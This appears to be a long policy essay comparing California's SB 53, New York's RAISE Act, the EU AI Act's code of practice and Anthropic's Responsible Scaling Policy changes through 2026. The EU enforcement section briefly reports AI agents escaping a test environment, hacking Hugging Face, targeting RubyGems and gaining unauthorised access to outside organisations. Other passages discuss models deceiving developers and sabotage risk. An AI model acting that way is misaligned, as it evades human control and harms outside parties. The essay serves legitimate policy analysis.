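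SB 53 also defines incidents more narrowly. SB 1047 would have counted the theft or escape of a model as soon as it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, while SB 53 counts theft and loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. SB 53 has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which requires no injury but does require a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many near misses, which are the most useful incidents to learn from, would therefore go unreported.

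SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in that it allows a fine for a missing document, whereas SB 1047's large fines applied only when a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat. Business groups complained that companies could pay $1 million for a paperwork error, though that is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and trivial for the largest developers.

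Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed. New York's legislators made a similar claim in the findings of their amended act, *S. 8828*, but added that not all developers were disclosing enough. If these accounts are right, neither law required much new safety work from the leading companies.

### Why the demands shrank

The veto seems to have caused the largest cut to the bill's requirements, and pressure from industry the next largest. The best evidence is the order in which the requirements changed. Wiener's first version of SB 53, in February 2025, contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He had dropped SB 1047's safety protocol, audits, release ban and liability before the state's experts published their final report and before Congress voted on overriding state laws.

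On the day of the veto, Newsom had announced an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so opponents of regulation could not easily dismiss a report in favour of it as the work of campaigners. In its final report, in June 2025, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation. The report led Wiener to expand SB 53 from its February version to include published frameworks and incident reports, though it also helped to establish the bill as a disclosure law.

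Lawmakers made a second round of cuts in September 2025, days before the final vote, and these did not follow from the expert report. According to the committee's analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed audits that were to start in 2030, even though the experts had emphasised independent evaluation. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although the experts had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left outside testers and auditors unprotected. The same committee had earlier approved the stronger version by 10 votes to 0, so that version probably had the votes to pass, but it was uncertain whether Newsom would sign it.

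The sponsors' statements fit this account, but they don't prove it. On the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called SB 1047 the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails. The statement doesn't suggest that the group had come to think the bill required too much. A year later the group was sponsoring SB 53 with Encode Justice and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Wiener told the committee that SB 53 would "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success", which answers the chamber of commerce's main charge against his first bill. Wiener and the sponsors appear to have changed their estimate of what the governor would sign, but their views on what would be desirable may have stayed the same.

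New York offers a rough comparison. Almost nine months after the Californian veto, its legislators passed the RAISE Act, which required annual audits, banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and set fines of up to $30 million. The veto had not persuaded advocates everywhere to ask for less. Governor Hochul then proposed what City & State New York (2025) described as a complete rewrite, and legislators won back only part of what she wanted to remove. Her stated objection was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

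California's law made Hochul's rewrite easier, because she could copy language that another Democratic governor had already signed. The veto of SB 1047 may therefore have indirectly weakened New York's law too. New York did keep some stronger provisions of its own. Its financial regulator can write further rules, and large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay towards supervision before they operate a frontier model in the state.

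The federal retreat mostly strengthened the case for state laws, so it is a poor explanation for why the later laws required less. Newsom had written in 2024 that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not, and Anthropic wrote in its letter that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". When Hochul announced her signature, she contrasted herself with a federal government that she said did not care about protecting people from AI. The threat of preemption may have encouraged New York to match California, since two matching laws are harder to attack as a patchwork. But that would better explain why the laws are similar than why both are weak.

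Another reading is that the first version of SB 1047, not the veto, did the damage, because it alarmed so many companies that they organised against AI safety bills in general, and no later amendment could undo that. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered that April already imposed duties on computing suppliers as well as developers, and created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. The legislature softened the bill over the summer, but by then the opposition had formed. Anthropic's behaviour fits this reading well, since it became more favourable as the legislature amended the bill, and when it endorsed SB 53 it praised disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

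A gentler first draft of SB 1047 might have won over Anthropic sooner, but some trade associations would probably have fought any bill with binding duties. Wiener's 2025 bill had no release ban, shutdown requirement or audits, and its fine was $1 million. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked him for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further. Some of their objections repeated what they had said about SB 1047, including that small developers such as China's DeepSeek can build risky models too. It is less clear whether SB 1047's first draft gave them allies they would otherwise have lacked.

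### The attempts to override state laws

The Senate rejected preemption in July 2025, but by November Republicans in Congress were again promoting language to block the enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Congress did not pass the language, and Trump's executive order that December could not cancel a state statute. In March 2026 the White House was still urging Congress to override the state laws.

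The most serious attempt so far to suspend state laws on AI development came on 4 June 2026, in a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have suspended those laws for three years and, in return, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These audits would have been more frequent than the annual ones that California gave up to get SB 53 passed and that New York dropped in March 2026.

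House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A supporter of strong regulation might reasonably give up SB 53, a weak existing law, for a federal promise of real audits. But the trade would also stop states from passing anything stronger for three years, a long time in AI development.

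Neither state law has been overturned. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The privacy group EPIC, which has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state laws since December 2025, says that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). After November's midterm elections, Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith et al. (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mixture of state laws to continue but think that a federal standard and tougher oversight have become more likely.

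Waiting for Washington to remove the state rules has so far been a bad strategy for developers. A large developer that delayed complying with California's rules in the hope of preemption would by now have been exposed to fines for eleven months.

### Larger demands return in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 went well beyond SB 1047, which suggests that the veto and Trump's election did not permanently limit people to asking for narrow measures like SB 53. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions, but would not have controlled how fast the whole field moved.

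In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw AI systems that are far more capable than people or have certain "precursor" traits. By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

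So larger demands returned in less than two years, but the laws legislators enact have stayed narrow for longer. The sponsors of SB 1047 had narrowed their aims to get a governor's signature, whereas many of those making the larger demands in 2026 were company employees and members of Congress responding to much more capable AI. Their proposals are therefore weak evidence that the original sponsors had kept their old ambitions.

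The Sanders and Casar bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

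## The EU AI Act's code of practice and the work it requires of developers

The EU's AI Act requires more of developers than the disclosure laws that California and New York settled for. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

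### Which models the Act covers

The Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of Article 55, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the strongest models and can spread at scale. Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

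Nobody can measure that directly, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and in SB 1047, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 exceeded it. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

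The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and pressed the Commission to address the problem. The European Commission says the threshold is under review. If it stays the same, smaller companies will spend money documenting models that are far from the frontier, and a small regulator will have to review that documentation.

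### What the code tells developers to do

The code of practice sets out specific tasks for meeting the duties that the Act states in a few lines. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to prove compliance another way and should expect more paperwork. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

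The developer first writes a safety framework. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the developer's model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had used much the same structure since 2023. The code adds a forecast of when the developer expects its models to pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and gives an unredacted copy of every version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

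Next the developer identifies the risks of a particular model. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, it must always consider four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk it finds.

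The developer must then run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for behaviour that nobody predicted. It runs lighter tests throughout development and a full assessment before release. It uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin because testers may not have found everything the model can do.

A developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or limiting access to vetted users, and then assess the model again. It also has to protect the model from theft, including by its own employees, unless people can already download a more capable model for free. As written, this is close to the release ban that California's legislature passed and Newsom vetoed.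 The main difference is that each company writes its own definition of "acceptable", though it has to justify the definition to the AI Office.

The developer sets all this out in a report on each model. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office trusts the company and has an interim version. It explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test so that officials can check how the model behaved. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

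Under the code, outside evaluators should normally test a model before release. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already known to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must explain why in the report. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These protections for independent researchers are unusually concrete, although the code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate.

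Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A developer has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline also covers cases where a model copies itself out of the company's control. Developers must report these even if no one is killed or injured, unlike under SB 53.

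### Who signed

Twenty-one companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of the others are small European firms whose models were probably trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the safety chapter likely doesn't apply to them.

Some signatories were more enthusiastic than others. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the code advanced the transparency, safety and accountability that the company had long supported. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

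Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said the rest of the code was harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

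xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the most expensive part of the code, at least for a company that wanted to train on copyrighted material. Refusing to sign did not free Meta from the Act, so the refusal says more about how Meta wanted to deal with regulators than about how much safety work it planned to do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for ignoring them. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

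The EU did delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. But the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that enforcement for general-purpose models would begin on time. So the US retreat from AI regulation did not extend to the EU rules that mattered most to developers' safety teams.

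The AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies since 2025 and planned to use formal powers only when those discussions fell short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, contrasts these requests with the very cooperative approach that came before.

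The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

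Two incidents that summer gave the questions some urgency. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents and that the AI Office sent formal requests after finding them insufficient. According to the European Commission, its scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. The AI Office had not announced a fine under these rules by early December.

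It is unclear how much of a company's internal testing the Act covers. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, the Act would not cover the stage at which the OpenAI agent escaped. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. The dispute matters for safety budgets because, if the exemption applies, a company could do much less to contain a model during development and still comply.

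Incident reporting has a similar problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report about another episode, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems episode and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this. The Act does not make clear how bad an incident has to be to count as "serious". In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch, who sits on the Commission's scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians conclude that OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face attack but that future incidents may fall outside the rule.

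The AI Office is also short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people when enforcement began. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 staff, out of more than 140 in the whole office. Both figures are far below the 100 that the drafters of the safety chapter wanted. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Each model report could contain hundreds of pages of test results, and a developer that suspects nobody will read them closely has less reason to do the work well.

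### New safety work, or old work on paper?

Most of what the code requires of the leading companies already existed in some form. The additions are mainly in the details:

| Task | Leading developers' practice before August 2025 | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one | Forecasts for the next risk tier, a yearly review, an unredacted copy for the AI Office |
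| Report on each model | Public "system cards", with results the company selected | All relevant results, random samples and six-month plans, for officials |
| Outside evaluation | By invitation, on the company's terms | Expected before release; free access afterwards |
| Incident reports | Mostly at the company's discretion | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Management | Different in each company | Named people responsible for each part of risk management |

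Anthropic's account supports the view that the law mostly recorded what the company was already doing. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said much of the content had evolved from practices it had followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage or loss of control, and explains how the company tests for these risks, secures its models and responds to incidents.

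Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework, as a voluntary document that could go beyond the law or differ from it. This sensibly avoids turning every ambition into a legal promise, but it also lets Anthropic loosen the policy without breaking the law, as long as it keeps the commitments in its compliance framework. Whether regulation protected a particular safeguard therefore depends on which of the two documents contains it.

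OpenAI similarly connected its existing work to the law at the end of July 2026, two days before enforcement began. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes a document that matches the company's safety, security and transparency work to the code. A company can write such a document without starting any new research, so it is weak evidence of new effort. But companies also have reason to present new legal duties as things they already did, because this makes them look responsible.

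METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an example framework for an imaginary developer. The framework drew mainly on the third draft of the code and secondarily on a comparison of existing company policies, and the two were fairly easy to combine. One would expect this overlap if the code's drafters had started from what the companies were doing.

Incident reporting is the requirement most likely to have created new work for developers. No EU rule of this kind existed when OpenAI published its first framework in 2023, and in 2026 the company reported the Hugging Face attack to a regulator. In September it announced an internal process for reporting misbehaving models faster. The Commission had warned developers earlier that month to take incident reports seriously, so the law may have helped prompt the change. But researchers had made the RubyGems episode public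 only days before, and former staff were criticizing OpenAI, so it would have needed a better process even without the AI Act.

A company that had no safety framework before the law would be a better test of the code's effect. Mistral is the obvious candidate, since it promised a framework at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 but was still missing from METR's 2025 list of companies that had one. If Mistral now tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, the code deserves much of the credit. Outsiders may struggle to find out, because signatories send the full documents to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

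### How the list of risks shrank

The drafters changed the list of compulsory risks between drafts, which altered how much new work the code would create. The first draft, in November 2024, had six: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even unchanged passages might not be kept. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in March 2025, listed only the four compulsory risks that are in the final version.

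Automated AI research was no longer listed separately and became one possible source of loss of control. Discrimination moved to a list of risks that developers only had to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made fundamental rights optional. The final text partly addressed this objection by requiring developers to go through the other types of risk and decide which apply to their models. Developers still have much more freedom in handling the risk of discrimination than the risk of biological weapons.

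The shorter list is closer to what the companies' own frameworks already covered, except for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, choosing to handle it outside its framework, three months before the final code required developers to address harmful manipulation. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, and Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework does not mention manipulation among the main risks.

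### Does compliance take people away from research?

Critics worry that the code will make safety researchers spend time on documents for Brussels instead of working out how to make models safer. No major developer has published figures for the staff or money it devotes to the code, so outsiders can't tell how much research is being displaced. The figures would need to separate new work from work the company already did, and show whether it hired more staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and the code requires the work of 15, but 10 of them were already running tests and writing reports. The code then adds work for 5 people. If the safety budget is fixed, those 5 are lost to research, but if the company hires 5 more people, its own research loses nobody.

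People who can test a model for dangerous abilities are scarce, so a company that needs more of them will probably hire from universities, government institutes or outside evaluators, and the field as a whole might lose the work they did there. The AI Office is competing for the same people. The code's drafters urged it to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which sends recruiters to California and pays technical staff far more than civil servants usually earn. The Commission's 60-member scientific panel also takes some time from people who run outside evaluators, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

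The code limits the burden on companies by letting them cover several models in one report, refer to documents they have already sent, and avoid repeating assessments that are still valid. Smaller companies can also give less detail. These provisions should help most with routine updates, but they won't help much when a company releases a far more capable model, which is also when its safety researchers are busiest.

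Defenders of the code reply that legal duties protect safety teams when a company wants to cut costs or release a model quickly. The text offers some support for this, since it requires company leaders to ensure that the people who manage risk get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code also suggests that the senior person who monitors risk should not also run research or products. A safety lead who can't get enough computing time to test a model before release now has a legal argument against the product team, and the company's rivals have the same duty.

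The word "appropriate" is too vague to be much help in justifying a budget. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, was meant to help companies apply this part of the code. It focuses on who should be responsible for what and covers resources in less depth.

The protection is also much stronger for tests, security and monitoring, which the AI Office can ask about, than for research that may take years to produce a usable safeguard. The code encourages developers to advance the science of AI safety. Its duty to match the state of the art should force companies to adopt better methods once they exist, but a company can meet that duty by waiting for others to invent them.

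## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The people who designed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023 hoped laws would eventually make its contents compulsory for every developer. In February 2026 the company withdrew the policy's best-known promise, to stop work on a model it could not make safe, and cited the political climate as one of its reasons. Several people close to the decision have explained it publicly, and they disagree about how much regulation had to do with it.

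### If-then commitments

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 Anthropic's models needed only ASL-2. If a model became able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to meet ASL-3, which required stronger barriers to misuse and better protection of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what they should contain. If a model was about to become too capable for its existing safeguards, the company would pause until it had better ones. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

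Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on its policy. He gives three original aims. The first was to speed up work on safeguards, because a company that had publicly tied a safeguard to a capability would hurry to build it, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to let companies show which practices were workable, so that lawmakers could later require them. The third was to help people agree on how dangerous AI was becoming, using tests linked to specific dangers. He says a voluntary pause was never a main aim. If politicians came to care a great deal about AI risk, he expected the law to treat the companies' policies as a minimum and build on them. If they didn't, the policies might be the best anyone could get. The plan therefore had some value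 either way, but far more if strong regulation followed.

METR's outline for these policies also suggested an escape clause. A company could continue if reckless rivals were pushing ahead and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version had only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. If a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate.

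The hope for regulation partly came true. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all require large developers to have one. Anthropic counts this as a success. But Karnofsky thinks no government came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or requiring developers to pause if they lack them.

### What the promise moved inside the company

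The policy's clearest effect was on defenses against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and the chatbot's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy. Other teams had to run the classifiers cheaply inside Anthropic's products, handle complaints from customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that sold access to the models to use the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and some had their own views on what was dangerous. A written company goal, with a senior officer responsible for it, got them to cooperate.

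He believes Anthropic would not have reached the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. He is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

Karnofsky thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to hire and build more security capacity. The policy also concentrated the work on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the company's systems, so that files as large as the weights would be slow to steal. He calls those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected dull, general improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He accepts some of the blame because he stressed weight security himself in the past.

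Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant that a skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard, which he thinks the company would probably have met without the new data limits. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. Its stated reason was that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to jailbreak the model than steal its weights.

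The testing rules also shifted effort, not always for the better. The policy's first version required a full round of tests every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this forced teams to test often when they could have tested more thoroughly or improved their methods. In its 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The weak tests were more serious than the short delay because they can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the deadline gave teams a reason to accept them.

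This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary promise can redirect a company's staff. Karnofsky led the policy's rewrite, so he had a motive to emphasise the old version's drawbacks, but he also credits the old version for the classifiers. Nobody has published how many people or how much computing power the work took, so the size of the shift is unknown.

### The levels nobody could reach

The ASL-3 standard was hard to meet but possible. For the next levels, staff generally understood the policy to require security that would stop even state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. A RAND report on securing model weights had described the highest standard, protection against the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that security in time without pausing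 development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same.

The distant target did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would be pushed back. Worse, if Anthropic had concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have had to stop or slow down on its own, so the people assessing the models felt what Karnofsky calls enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think they made any unreasonable judgments.

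On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy then dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Reaching the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The company had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its stronger models, so it did not abandon the analysis. But it removed the requirement as it was becoming unable to say with confidence that its models fell below the threshold.

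### Version 3.0

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version sets these out side by side:

| What an AI system could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
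| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend similar protections to more uses; advise governments on detection | Show the same for well-funded groups, probably with security against state hackers |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Show that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
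| Automate AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment, invite outside review | Show safety against top states, against insiders up to the chief executive, and against the AI itself |

Anthropic says the right-hand column guides its planning and lobbying, but that it cannot commit to following it alone. Security strong enough to stop state hackers now appears only in that column. The change reduced what Anthropic had promised for future models but left the safeguards on current models in place.

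Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every rival at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, usually with limited knowledge of what its competitors are doing.

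"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's hypothetical example of a doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. The company revised this definition in April and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

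Two new kinds of document partly replace the pause. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will publicly grade its progress on these goals but is not bound to meet them. It met two of the first goals by April, including one to launch ambitious security research projects. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. The target was for the system to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to report jailbreaks. This is real research, and it suggests that modest public goals can direct effort, although a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

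Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more than 60 pages long and includes a section on its own limitations. The policy requires outside experts to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version can't judge the conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review.

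Williams and Freund at first viewed the new policy negatively but warmed to it, mainly because of these reports. They would have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the Roadmap's goals. That would have cost Anthropic little compared with a pause, and it would have let outsiders see whether safety work's share of the company's resources was rising or falling.

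### Bad design or weak regulation?

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models were out by the time it ended. The other two reasons were "an anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements at the higher levels that would be very hard for one company to meet alone. The policy document itself emphasizes competition, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

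Karnofsky, by contrast, says the rewrite was primarily a correction of design flaws. He rejects the idea that Anthropic had just discovered that strong regulation was unlikely, because this was already clear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had publicly defended the original policy, gives regulation as the main reason. He argued that the case for such policies depended heavily on governments turning them into law, that it no longer held because this had become extremely unlikely, and that the new version relies on transparency instead.

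These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Weak regulation was not new in 2026, but it could still have been a cause that the company was slow to act on. Karnofsky recalls that the policy appeared when the prospects for strict rules were near their peak, and that anyone projecting forward from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. He also says the situation might be different if there were broad political will to slow AI down until it was safe.

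The dates give each side something:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First if-then commitments |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months, fewer fixed methods, wider escape clause |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of ASL-3 security |
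| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Full rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | New definitions of some thresholds; more power for the Trust; fewer staff see complete Risk Reports |

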